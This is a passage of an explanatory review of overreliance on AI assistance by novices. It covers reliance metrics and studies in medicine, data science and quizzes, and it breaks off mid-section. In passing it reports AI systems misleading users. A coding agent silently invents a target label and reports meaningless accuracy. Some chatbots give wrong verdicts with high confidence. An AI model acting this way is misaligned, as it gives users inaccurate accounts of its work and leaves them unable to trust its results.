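# Overreliance on AI assistance among novice users: why they are vulnerable, how it is monitored, and how product teams can respond

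## What counts as overreliance, and who counts as a novice?

Overreliance on AI means accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong, or handing the system a task or decision that the person should have kept. In 1997, Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley, who studied how people work with automated machinery, called relying on automation too much "misuse" and relying on it too little "disuse". With today's AI, the worry is greatest for novices, people with little knowledge or practice in the task, because they can gain a lot from the help and often lack the skill to check it.

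*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026) describes an ordinary case among office workers. Twenty professionals at a large technology company had half an hour to build a model predicting which employees would leave their jobs, using an AI agent that writes and runs code. The dataset had no column recording who had left, as the instructions stated. If no one intervenes, the agent invents a "leaver" label from some of the other columns, predicts that label from the same columns, and reports accuracy of 90% or more. That figure is meaningless because the model has only recovered a rule the agent made up.

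One participant, a senior designer, pasted the whole brief into the agent and asked for a plan, then sent one more prompt asking whether the prototype met all the requirements. The resulting notebook got full marks for completeness, but the designer had not noticed the missing label or the circular model and could not explain afterwards how the model worked. Eleven of the 15 participants who trained a model submitted one with this flaw, and none of the eleven noticed it. Ma and colleagues chose the task to elicit this mistake, so the count can't be used to estimate how often it happens elsewhere.

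### Reliance is what people do, trust is what they feel

*Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) defines overreliance as adopting a system's output when it is wrong, or delegating to a system when delegation is undesirable. The designer did both, by accepting a broken model and by letting the agent decide what "leaving the company" would mean.

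Delegating an exercise meant to teach a method is a mistake even if the student gets back a faultless answer. The delegation half of the definition is harder to apply, because somebody has to settle which decisions belong to the person. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which deals with tests of AI use at work, treats knowing which decisions these are as part of what such a test should cover. Microsoft's *Overreliance on AI*, a guide for product builders, leaves out delegation but counts accepting incomplete output as overreliance, along with accepting incorrect output.

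Reliance is acting on an AI's output, a behaviour that an observer can see. Trust is an attitude, a willingness to depend on the system because one expects it to do well. Trust makes reliance more likely, but people also rely on a system to save time or effort, or because they see no alternative. Another designer in the study by Ma and colleagues reported the least comfort with delegating of all 20 participants but delegated the work anyway: "I feel uncomfortable asking AI to do it. But I need to." Across the group, the trust people reported beforehand correlated with their confidence in the finished work (rank correlation 0.68) but not significantly with its graded quality. The sample is small, but the result is reason to be wary of using a trust survey to measure overreliance.

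Defining overreliance as a behaviour also means that it counts whatever the user's motive. Ibrahim and colleagues describe it as typically unintentional. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which uses their definition, says it may also come from user error or from a wish to avoid responsibility for a decision. The motive probably matters a good deal when choosing a remedy.

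Underreliance, the opposite failure, is rejecting or ignoring correct output that would have helped. It can arise when people overrate their own ability or give too much weight to an earlier machine error. Liao, in *Facilitating Appropriate Reliance on AI*, describes appropriate reliance as adopting AI outputs when, and only when, they are good. Anyone measuring one failure has to measure the other too, because a user who rejects everything never overrelies but gets no benefit from the AI.

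### A senior professional can be a novice

Job titles are a poor guide to who is a novice. Ma and colleagues scored their participants on data-science skills and split them into novices and experts at the widest gap in the scores. Five of the 11 senior staff scored as novices at this task, including a software engineer with more than ten years in the role. Two of the nine juniors scored as experts.

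This situation is common outside the laboratory too. OpenAI's *How AI is expanding what people do at work* (2026) analysed more than 800,000 messages from ChatGPT users in the United States. Most work messages were about tasks common to nearly every job, such as writing emails, but 16.8% were about tasks that belong to an occupation other than the sender's. Excluding the messages about common tasks, the share was 43.5%. Not all of those senders were novices (a marketer may be good with websites), but many must have been asking for work they had never learned to do or check.

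Knowledge of the task is also separate from experience with AI. Someone who uses a chatbot every day may be good at phrasing requests and still have no idea whether a statistical model is sound, while a statistician who has never used an AI agent could spot the circular label at once. People can also be experts in their trade but new to the material, like the ten experienced developers whom Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen (2026) watched use an AI agent on an unfamiliar codebase in *Beyond the Prompt*. How well the developers did the task was distinct enough from how well they could explain it that the two together sorted them into four types.

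People's beliefs about their own expertise, which may not match what they know, also affect how they rely on AI. According to *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025), earlier research links high confidence in a first answer with sticking to it, particularly when the answer is right. The trade magazine R&D World, reporting on a study from Microsoft Research and Carnegie Mellon University, described a similar pattern among professionals: those confident in their expertise tended to engage critically with AI output, while those without that confidence were more prone to accept it passively. People can also misjudge their own conduct. Ma and colleagues asked participants to rate how involved they stay when working with AI, on a five-point scale, and then rated the recorded sessions on the same scale. Seven of the 12 novices had overstated their involvement and none had understated it. Part of the gap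 may not reflect misjudgment, since the question was about their usual work and the task was unfamiliar.

Researchers often combine these things. The expertise score that Ma and colleagues used averages 28 survey answers, which cover years of experience and practice without AI but also practice with AI and self-rated confidence. A low score therefore marks someone as inexperienced, unconfident or both. This is reasonable for a small exploratory study, but researchers cannot tell from the score which of these factors matters. Another problem is the lack of comparison between novices and experts. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that 20 of them used lay people or crowd workers, so most of this evidence comes from people without special knowledge of the task. Finding out whether they overrely more than experts would require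 comparing the two groups directly.

### Three measures and a worked example

The simplest measure is the accepted-error rate, the share of the AI's wrong outputs that the user adopted. Calculating it requires only an answer key and the user's final answers.

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, wanted to know something further, namely whether the AI had changed the person's mind. In their procedure a person answers alone, sees the AI's answer, and then answers again. This yields two ratios:

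Relative AI reliance = switches to the AI's right answer ÷ cases where the person was first wrong and the AI right

Relative self-reliance = refusals of the AI's wrong answer ÷ cases where the person was first right and the AI wrong

Both run from 0 to 1, and a perfect user would score 1 on each. Schemmer and colleagues doubt that anyone will, because some AI errors follow no pattern that a person could learn to notice. Their measures leave out cases where the person and the AI agree from the start, since nobody can tell whose judgement the person followed. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) applies the same restriction in its formula for the level of reliance, Pr[a = y_AI | y_AI ≠ y_H], the probability that the decision-maker takes the AI's recommendation given that it differs from the human one.

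To see how the measures work, suppose a novice faces 20 cases with two possible answers each, and the AI is right on 16 of them. Without the AI, the novice is right on 10 of those 16 and on 2 of the other 4.

| Novice's first answer | AI's answer | Cases | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 10 | 10 |
| Wrong | Right | 6 | 5 |
| Right | Wrong | 2 | 1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2 | 0 |

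Accuracy rises from 60% (12 of 20) to 80% (16 of 20). Relative AI reliance is 5 out of 6, about 83%, and relative self-reliance is 1 out of 2. By most standards the AI has been a great help, but the novice accepted 3 of the AI's 4 errors. In one case the novice switched away from a right answer. In the other two, the novice had already picked the same wrong answer as the AI and saw no reason to change it.

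The average hides this because the AI is right four times as often as it is wrong, so agreeing with it usually gives the right answer. A novice who copied every AI answer would also score 80%, but would accept all four errors. A warier novice, who switched correctly in only 4 of the 6 cases but held firm in both of the other two, would score 80% as well and accept only two errors. The three novices' scores would differ on material where the AI is right only half the time. If their habits and unaided skill stayed the same, the copier would average 50%, the novice in the table about 59% and the wary one about 69%, compared with 56% for working alone.

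The share of AI answers a person follows is no better a guide to overreliance. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right two-thirds of the time and people who follow it two-thirds of the time. Their accuracy could be anything from 33% to 100%, depending on which third of its answers they reject.

### When a wrong answer costs nothing extra

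Only one of the three errors that the novice accepted made the outcome worse. On the other two, the novice would have been wrong without the AI too. Schemmer and colleagues also see an ethical difference between an error that the AI led someone into and an error on a case the person could not have solved unaided.

Researchers disagree about whether to count such cases. Raees and Papangelis found ten studies that use an older definition, which would count all three acceptances as overreliance, and ten that follow Schemmer and colleagues and would count only the one harmful switch. The denominator for harmful switches also varies. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) divides them by the cases in which the user first disagreed with the AI and the AI was wrong, which here gives 1 in 2. A formula in Raees and Papangelis's review divides them by all initial disagreements, which gives 1 in 8. The same novice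 can therefore have an overreliance rate of 75%, 50% or 12.5% on the same 20 cases, so readers can learn very little from a percentage published without its formula.

Relative self-reliance better measures the harm done by the AI's advice, while the accepted-error rate shows how many of the AI's mistakes remain in the work someone receives. The "no extra damage" argument also depends on what would have happened without the AI. That is easy to establish in a two-choice task. It is less certain for the designer with the attrition model, who would quite likely have built no model or asked a data scientist. Either would have been better than a worthless model with a reported accuracy of 90%.

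Real participants can also rely on AI too little. Schemmer and colleagues had 200 people recruited online each judge whether 16 hotel reviews were fake or genuine, choosing the reviews so that the AI was right on half. Among those who saw the AI's verdict without an explanation, relative self-reliance was 72% and relative AI reliance only 30%. They switched 28% of the time when switching was a mistake and 30% of the time when it was right, which looks more like a general reluctance to switch than the ability to pick out wrong advice that Schemmer and colleagues infer from the 72%. Their accuracy was 55.5% alone and 53.9% with the AI.

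All these ratios require a single recommendation and an answer key, and the two relative ones also require the user's first answer. A conversation with a chatbot often has none of these. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that a user may accept one claim in a reply and reject the next, or adopt the argument but ignore the conclusion, and that by the tenth message it is hard to tell which ideas came from the user and which from the AI. They propose judging by outcomes, with overreliance defined as relying on the AI and not getting the result one wanted. This definition is workable for open-ended tasks, but it omits the comparison with working alone, so it also counts people who would have failed without AI.

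## Do novices overrely more than experts?

In most direct comparisons, novices accept more of an AI's mistakes than experts do, though the gap is sometimes small and experts still accept many. On some tasks, experts lose more by rejecting good advice than by accepting bad advice.

The largest comparison, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), tested 623 lay people, 153 primary care physicians and 320 medical students on photographs of skin disease, with and without AI help. *Nature Medicine* published it under a new title on 4 August 2026, with the same headline figures as the December 2025 preprint. In *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, Xu puts lay people's largest gain from correct advice at about 13% and their largest loss from wrong advice at about 21%.

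### Lay people judging moles

Each lay participant judged whether each of 12 photographs showed a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a nevus, an ordinary mole. They judged every image twice, once with the AI's classification and once without it. The AI was a working image classifier, but Xu and colleagues chose the images so that it classified exactly 10 of the 12 correctly.

Participants saw the AI's prediction in one of four forms. Some got only the prediction and the AI's confidence in it. Others also got a heat map of the areas that had influenced the prediction, a set of similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation from GPT-4V, an OpenAI language model that can read images.

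Average accuracy rose from 69.7% without the AI to 75.8% with it, mostly because people mistook fewer ordinary moles for cancer. Accuracy rose on the ten images the AI got right but fell by more on the two it got wrong. The table shows changes in percentage points, and its last column gives the AI accuracy at which gains and losses would cancel out.

| Form of the AI's advice | AI right | AI wrong | Average change | Break-even accuracy |
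|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 | 63% |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 | 62% |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 | 61% |
| Language-model explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 | 61% |

The language model's explanations made people follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. Compared with the prediction alone, they increased the loss from wrong advice by 6.5 points. Adjusting for differences between participants reduced the increase to 4.8 points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 9.3), so the extra harm could be anywhere from trivial to large. When the AI was right, people followed it more with written explanations than with heat maps or similar images, even when dermatologists had rated the text as poor. When the AI was wrong, the written explanations also weakened the match between people's confidence and their accuracy.

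### At what accuracy does the help stop helping?

The AI in this experiment was right 83% of the time, which is why people came out ahead. Suppose its accuracy were p and the two effects of the language-model version stayed the same. The average gain would vanish when

p × 13.4 = (1 − p) × 21.1, so p = 21.1 ÷ 34.5 ≈ 61%

Below that, lay people would do better alone. However, the effects would probably change. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, name a system's reliability as the strongest influence on trust, so people who noticed frequent errors would probably follow the AI less. The 61% is therefore a rough guide for an AI whose errors users don't notice, and novices are the most likely to miss them.

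The break-even point is almost the same for all four forms of advice, because the more persuasive forms increase the gains and the losses in roughly the same proportion. The written explanation leads to higher average accuracy than the bare prediction when the AI is right more than about 58% of the time. Above that rate, a product team that looked only at average accuracy would choose the written explanation, even though it does the most damage when the AI is wrong. Average accuracy also counts a missed melanoma and a false alarm as equally bad, although a missed melanoma is worse for the patient.

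Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, a senior member of the team, as saying that a wrong model hurts performance more than a right one helps it. That is true in percentage points, but it doesn't mean that people followed wrong advice more readily than right advice, because someone who is right 70% of the time alone has 30 points to gain and 70 to lose. If unaided accuracy was about the same on images where the advice was right as on images where it was wrong, correct advice with a written explanation fixed about 45% of the wrong answers, while wrong advice spoiled about 30% of the right ones. Lay people would then have had some ability to tell good advice from bad, though far too little to protect them.

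### Physicians and medical students

The physicians had a different and much harder task. They typed in up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 cases, drawn from 34 conditions, with help from an AI that was right about 79% of the time. Without the AI, their first diagnosis was right in only 11.5% of cases. The AI's help raised that by 21.5 percentage points, and wrong advice didn't measurably lower their accuracy, whatever form the advice took.

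The AI's errors lowered lay people's accuracy by 21 points but did not lower physicians' accuracy, and Xu and colleagues conclude that expertise protected the physicians. This is weak evidence for that conclusion, because the physicians were right in only about one case in nine, so bad advice could hardly lower their accuracy. Accuracy also stays the same when a physician replaces a wrong diagnosis with the AI's different wrong diagnosis, even though the physician has accepted an error.

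The medical students are a better comparison because they did the same task as the physicians. They relied on the AI more than the physicians did, both when it was right and when it was wrong. Xu and colleagues also counted "deferential" participants, whose final answers were right only when the AI was right. After adjustment, the share of deferential participants was about 7 percentage points higher among students than among physicians, with a confidence interval from 0.4 to 13 points. Lower expertise in skin disease was linked to a difference of similar size.

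On such a hard task, this measure can label people deferential when they just couldn't solve the cases. Someone who ignored the AI and diagnosed one case in nine correctly would still have a nearly 80% chance of misdiagnosing both of two cases where the AI was wrong. Part of the gap between students and physicians may therefore reflect how many cases each group could solve. The result suggests that less experienced people rely more on the AI, but the true difference could be quite small.

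The "deferential" label works better for lay participants, since someone with 70% accuracy would miss both of the images the AI got wrong by chance only about 9% of the time. Without the AI, deferential lay people had been right on 65.8% of images, compared with 72.5% for the others, and physicians showed the same pattern. So the people who most needed help were the most likely to go along with the AI's mistakes. The gap among lay people is less than one image in twelve, though, and the definition of "deferential" could explain some of it. Anyone who would have missed both of those images without the AI has two wrong answers in their unaided score and is also more likely to be labeled deferential.

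### Seeing the AI's answer first

Xu and colleagues also varied when people saw the AI's verdict. In the human-first version, people answered alone, then saw the verdict and answered again. In the AI-first version, they answered with the verdict in view, then reconsidered with it hidden.

Final accuracy was practically the same for both lay people and physicians whether or not the AI's advice came first. The order seemed to matter more for deference. Among lay people, the deferential share was 8.4 points higher on average when the AI's advice came first, but the difference was not statistically significant for any of the four forms of advice after adjustment (p-values from 0.067 to 0.170). The largest rise, 19 points, was among physicians who saw written explanations first. The 153 physicians were split across eight combinations of order and explanation, with about 19 people in each, so 19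 points is roughly four physicians.

The preprint describes this as "clear evidence" for letting clinicians answer first, and Columbia DBMI presents the effect among physicians as established. The evidence is better described as suggestive. Other experiments have tested answer-first designs more directly.

### Experience helps, but not enough

A study of radiologists avoids the main problems of the skin experiments, because everyone did the same task and was good at it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale for how suspicious a scan looks. The radiologists believed the suggested ratings came from a new AI product, but the researchers had scripted them. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and twelve of the next forty were wrong.

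| Readers | Correct ratings, right suggestion | Correct ratings, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestion was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the beginners, but they still got more than half of those scans wrong. The moderately experienced group scored only five percentage points higher than the beginners. When the suggestion was right, the three groups scored within three points of each other, so testing them only on those cases would not have shown how differently they handled the AI's errors. The experiment used a scripted system with an unusually high error rate, so the percentages may not carry over to a real clinic, though the order of the groups is more likely to.

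Training in AI doesn't remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

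The physicians who could see flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who could see sound ones, an adjusted difference of 14 points. The adjusted difference for first-choice diagnosis was 18.3 points. Consulting the AI was voluntary, and about 70% of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician. These differences are averages over six cases, only three of which had planted errors. If the errors did no harm on the other three, the drop on the flawed cases was about twice as large.

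The trial shows that qualified doctors with recent AI training, whom most employers would regard as well prepared, can be misled. It can't show whether they are misled less than novices, because it included no novices. It also had no group working without ChatGPT. The physicians given flawed recommendations had good advice on three cases and the others had it on six, so part of the difference between the groups is due to the first group getting less good advice.

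*Thinking Less, Trusting More* (2026), a survey of 299 students, offers weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Students who trusted generative AI more used it more routinely, and those who used it more routinely reported less mental engagement with their work. Prior experience with AI or academic work did not protect against this. The survey measured how students described their own thinking habits, not whether they accepted wrong answers. Years in academia are also a poor measure of whether a student knows the task at hand, so the result is stronger evidence against general experience as a safeguard than against task knowledge.

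### When experts reject good advice

Experts can also be worse off than novices with the same AI. *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 47 professionally trained tutors with 48 people recruited online. Both groups took a short lesson on praising students effectively, for example by mentioning the student's effort instead of just saying "good job". They then judged whether tutors' messages met that standard. Each person made 20 judgements without AI and 20 with each of four versions of the AI, which differed in how the AI explained its answer. The AI was right on 16 of every 20, and its first five answers were always right.

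Chen and colleagues report overreliance of 66.0% for the tutors and 74.4% for the untrained group, and underreliance of 19.5% and 13.1%. These averages include the round in which nobody saw any AI advice, so they understate the contrast. Averaging only the four versions with AI gives the following:

| | Trained tutors | Untrained participants |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong when the AI was wrong | 69.6% | 79.6% |
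| Wrong when the AI was right | 18.1% | 10.8% |
| Accuracy with AI | 71.6% | 75.5% |
| Accuracy without AI | 69.6% | 71.4% |

The untrained group accepted more of the AI's errors but still scored higher overall, because the AI was right 80% of the time. Both groups would have scored higher still by copying it every time. If each group's habits stayed the same, the tutors would outscore the untrained group only with an AI that was right less than about 58% of the time.

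The tutors were experts by training and job title, but without AI they were no better at this task than people who had just taken the lesson (last row of the table). Their lower overreliance therefore can't come from being much better at spotting errors. They agreed with the AI less often whether it was right or wrong, accepting 82% of its right answers and 70% of its wrong ones, compared with 89% and 80% for the untrained group. This seems to reflect professional confidence more than skill, although the groups also differed in age by 17 years on average.

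The difference between the tutors and the untrained group nearly disappeared when the AI gave its reasons in text without highlighting any part of the message. The tutors' error rate when the AI's advice was wrong rose to 75.0%, compared with 79.7% for the untrained group. Across both groups, text explanations increased overreliance and reduced underreliance, much as the written explanations did for lay people judging moles.

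Proven experts make the same kind of mistake in a competitive quiz. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) reports on two tournaments in which 23 experienced players, in nine teams, worked with AI teammates. In the part of the game that tested advice, each team agreed on an answer, saw answers from two AIs with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer. The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%, more than the 77.6% they would have scored by always picking the better of the two AIs.

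These teams failed to take up a correct AI answer in 3.9% of the cases where they had been wrong, and gave up a correct answer for a wrong one in 1.7% of the cases where they had been right. Both rates are low partly because of the cases they include. When a team was right, at least one AI usually agreed with it, so the team had little reason to switch. In the 62 cases where neither AI backed the team's right answer, the team abandoned it 12.9% of the time. Underreliance rose even more sharply when one AI repeated the team's mistake and the other had the right answer, with teams keeping their mistake in 20 of 31 cases (64.5%).

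Teams that were confident in a wrong answer passed up correct AI advice 16.9% of the time, compared with 1.1% for unsure teams. Similarly, in an experiment with 249 people by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, described in *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), those who overestimated their own competence tended to underrely on AI. Novices can also overestimate themselves, so some of them will underrely as experts do.

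Skill itself had a less consistent effect in the quiz. Gor and colleagues report that low-skill players were less well calibrated than high-skill ones, with a calibration gap of 22% compared with 8%. Among whole teams, however, skill at answering questions did not predict skill at using AI. Teams of middling skill had the best balance, while one strong team underrelied on AI and one weak team overrelied on it. Nine teams are too few for a firm conclusion, and the tournaments had no real novices, since even the weakest players were used to competition.

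### How general is the novice effect?

Earlier reviews summarised by Romeo and Conti found that experience may reduce overreliance but that experienced users still overrely. Their own review of 35 experiments published between 2015 and 2025 treats professional expertise as one influence among several, alongside knowledge of AI and the effort that checking takes. *Can Less Be More?*, by de Vries, Franke and Schrills, compared 11 physicians with 10 medical students on children's forearm fractures and found no significant difference in how the two groups responded to a less automated system, but a study of 21 people could have detected only a very large difference.

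There is fairly good evidence that novices overrely more than experts on tasks where knowledge lets a person check the answer, such as reading a scan. The size of the gap is much less certain, with estimates ranging from about 7 points between medical students and physicians, on a flawed measure, to about 26 points between the least and most experienced radiologists. Most of this evidence comes from medical tasks with a single recommendation and a known right answer. It is still unclear whether the gap is as wide in long conversations with a chatbot, or in work such as programming and legal drafting.

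When the AI is better at the task than experts are, but they feel sure of their own answer, their main error is likely to be underreliance. This describes the trained tutors and confident quiz teams. The mammogram study suggests that experts don't always err in this direction.

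## Why do novices miss the AI's mistakes?

People usually catch an AI's mistake because they expected a different answer or know how to test the one they got. Novices often lack the knowledge to do either. They may also leave out facts that the AI needs, and they rarely learn how often they accepted a wrong answer. Researchers have mostly observed these problems together, so it is unclear how much each one contributes.

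### No answer of their own

When users have already worked out an answer, a different answer from the AI warns them of a possible mistake, but users who don't know the answer have nothing to compare it with.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants were asked six hard questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers picked questions that their chatbot nearly always got wrong. In the first experiment, people without AI declined 36% of the questions, while people who could consult the chatbot declined 6%. In a later experiment, where the chatbot's answer appeared automatically, the shares were 35% and 1%.

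In one of the experiments, access to the chatbot cut the share of correct answers from 28% to 10%, while average confidence rose from 30 to 76. When people with the chatbot were paid ten cents for each right answer and charged ten cents for each wrong one, they consulted it less often and got 17% right. People without AI got 33% right under the same terms.

These figures don't measure how much harm a chatbot does in ordinary use, because the experiments deliberately used wrong advice. Several leading models answered most of the same questions correctly. The experiments do show that a ready answer can stop someone from thinking "I don't know", a thought that might otherwise have led them to look up the answer.

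An AI's answer can also keep people from thinking of ideas they would have had themselves. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch, 2025), 300 people planned four events, such as a camping trip and a dinner party. About half, chosen at random, saw a plan written by GPT-4 for each of two events. The researchers had deleted three steps from each plan. This group supplied 17.9% of the missing steps, compared with 24.7% for people working alone.

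Their plans were still more complete on average, covering 55.5% of the steps in a model answer, compared with 43.5% for people without the advice. But the advice made people slightly worse at noticing the steps it left out. People who felt confident about planning the event supplied more of these steps, with or without the advice. This fits the idea that people who know a task compare the AI's list with one of their own.

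### Not knowing what to check

Ma and colleagues gave 20 professionals a task involving a coding agent. The agent might, for example, label anyone who works late and rarely meets their manager a "leaver", then predict that label almost perfectly from working hours and meetings.

A user can check for this circularity without programming by asking how the agent made the label and whether the model uses the same variables to predict it. But a novice has to know to ask these questions, and non-specialists see the high accuracy as good news, while a specialist would find it suspicious.

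Novices' notebooks (the documents holding the code and its results) were 14.6% more complete than experts' on average, but experts scored higher on understanding. Ma and colleagues tested whether participants could name the model they had built, explain its label and input variables, and recognise both the missing data and the circularity.

| | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Ran a full analysis with example outputs | 6 of 12 | 2 of 8 |
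| Average validity of the notebook | 50% | 59% |
| Submitted a circular model, of those who trained one | 7 of 9 | 4 of 6 |
| Could explain which variables the model used | 1 of 10 | 4 of 7 |
| Recognised the circularity problem | 0 | 2 |
| Average understanding score | 22% | 51% |

The experts' scores varied widely. Some were the highest in the study, but three of the eight experts scored zero. One of those three, a data scientist, gave the work to several subagents and ran out of time before reviewing their output. Expertise did little to prevent the flaw, since four of the six experts who trained a model submitted a circular one. Both people who recognised the problem were data scientists.

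The study is small and exploratory, with one company, one task and a half-hour limit, and Ma and colleagues present its results as hypotheses. The 29-point gap in understanding could be due to chance, because there were only 18 scores and they varied widely. The finding that no novice recognised the circularity is stronger evidence, although six of the eight experts missed it too.

Novices can miss the AI's mistakes even when they read its responses carefully or have agents check the work. One novice who read through the agent's responses said, "I don't understand it and cannot really pick out issues", and kept reading. Another had agents critique each other's work and ended up with a complete notebook but a circular model.

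Ma and colleagues also gave everyone a flawed analysis to review without AI. About 70% noticed that the analysis excluded people who hadn't adopted the tool under study, which was stated openly in the text. Nobody noticed that the text described a negative correlation when the correlation in the results was almost exactly zero. To catch that error, a reader had to compare the claim with the results.

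Bo, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Who's the Leader?*, gave eight novice machine-learning engineers access to ChatGPT and a faulty script for predicting whether a person had a high income. The script had three planted problems: the model was free to memorise its training data, the data wasn't shuffled before being split for testing, and the data included too few high earners. Two participants tackled all three. The original script scored 0.16 on one measure and the finished scripts scored between 0 and 0.28, so at least one participant made it worse.

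The researchers then classified each conversation turn by whether the participant or ChatGPT was leading. Some participants led by asking planned questions, such as which settings matter most for this type of model. Others asked "What is wrong with this code?" and followed ChatGPT's suggestions. Four of the five highest scorers led in at least half of their turns. Overreliance was more common when ChatGPT led, and underreliance was more common when the participant led.

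The scores correlated strongly (0.93) with participants' results on a five-question knowledge quiz taken beforehand, but not with their self-rated experience. With only eight people, the true correlation could be from about 0.65 to 0.99. People may also lead the conversation because they know the subject, in which case telling novices to take the lead would help little. Many of these participants did not know which performance figures to look at, so they could not tell whether a suggested fix had worked.

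### Mistaking polish for quality

A language model can produce a complete and well-organised analysis whether the content is right or wrong. It's reasonable to take these qualities as a sign of understanding when the writer is a person, but they are an unreliable sign in a model's output, where novices depend on them most.

*A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) draws on several earlier studies to argue that instant, fluent answers remove the sense of difficulty that normally prompts people, especially novices, to check. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) cites research from 2005 in which people were strongly overconfident about material that felt fluent. This supports the explanation only indirectly, because the research concerned people's judgements of their own learning.

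In the study by Ma and colleagues, a finished notebook was a poor sign of understanding. Participants with high understanding scores completed 30% of the required work on average, while those with low scores completed 76%. The time limit explains some of this difference, because participants who stopped to investigate had less time to complete the work. Even so, a manager who saw only the notebooks would have misjudged who understood the analysis.

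The best evidence that presentation itself misleads people comes from the dermatology experiment, where wrong advice hurt lay people's performance more when it came with a written explanation. It is less clear whether polished presentation sways novices more than experts, because few experiments have varied it for both groups on the same task.

Chatbots can also sound certain when they are wrong. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, John, Singh and Panachakel (2026) gave three chatbots 60 cases in Indian contract law and asked for a verdict and a confidence rating from 1 to 10. Meta AI gave a wrong verdict with a confidence of 9 or 10 in 31.7% of cases, Perplexity in 15.0% and ChatGPT in 6.7%. The instructions told the chatbots to answer as a senior judge and reach a definite verdict, which may have raised their ratings. In the medical trial by Bean and colleagues, one participant explained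 a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

A model could warn people by declining questions it can't answer correctly, but models differ widely in how often they guess instead. Suppose two models each can't answer 20 out of 100 questions. If the first guesses wrongly on half of those 20 and the second on only one, people get 10 wrong answers without warning from the first model and one from the second.

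Novices may therefore be much safer with some models than with others, at least for factual questions. A model's refusal rate on such questions is weak evidence about flaws in longer work, such as the circular label.

### Leaving out what the AI needed to know

Some AI mistakes happen because the user's question leaves out important information. Patients often don't know which symptoms matter, so a doctor interviews them, whereas a chatbot depends heavily on what people choose to type.

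Bean, Payne and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial, reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026). They asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine themselves in medical scenarios, name the conditions that might be responsible and choose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants used one of three language models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

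Given the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2%. These participants were no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and worse at naming conditions.

On average, the models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, 26 percentage points less often than when they were given the whole scenario. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the transcripts closely and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those 16, the person added more symptoms later.

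The models were also inconsistent. When two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, one got the correct advice to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. A novice who sees only one of these replies has no sign that a small change in wording would have produced the opposite advice.

An even larger loss, at least 34 points, came between the conversation and the person's final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were relevant. Of the conditions people listed in their final answers, 38.7% were relevant, so picking from the suggestions at random would have worked nearly as well. Many people left out a correct suggestion, which is underreliance. The trial is therefore better evidence that lay people struggle to tell good suggestions from bad ones than that they accept too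 many.

The study by Bean and colleagues had no group of doctors using the same chatbots, so it can't show how much medical knowledge would have helped. Newer models may also ask better questions, but Bean and colleagues think that higher scores on medical tests might not lead to better results for real users.

A question can also contain a mistake. One of the novice engineers in the study by Bo and colleagues asked ChatGPT for code to standardise the data, a step that this type of model doesn't need. ChatGPT supplied the code without correcting the assumption. A precise but mistaken question like this can produce a neat solution to the wrong problem. A vague question may get a broader answer, but ChatGPT sometimes listed more than ten possible fixes, and participants could not sort through them in time.

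### Misjudging how well the work went

People who can tell when their work might be wrong can check it or ask for help. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) tested how well people can tell. They had 246 people in the United States use ChatGPT to solve 20 logic problems from the Law School Admission Test, prompting it at least once for each problem.

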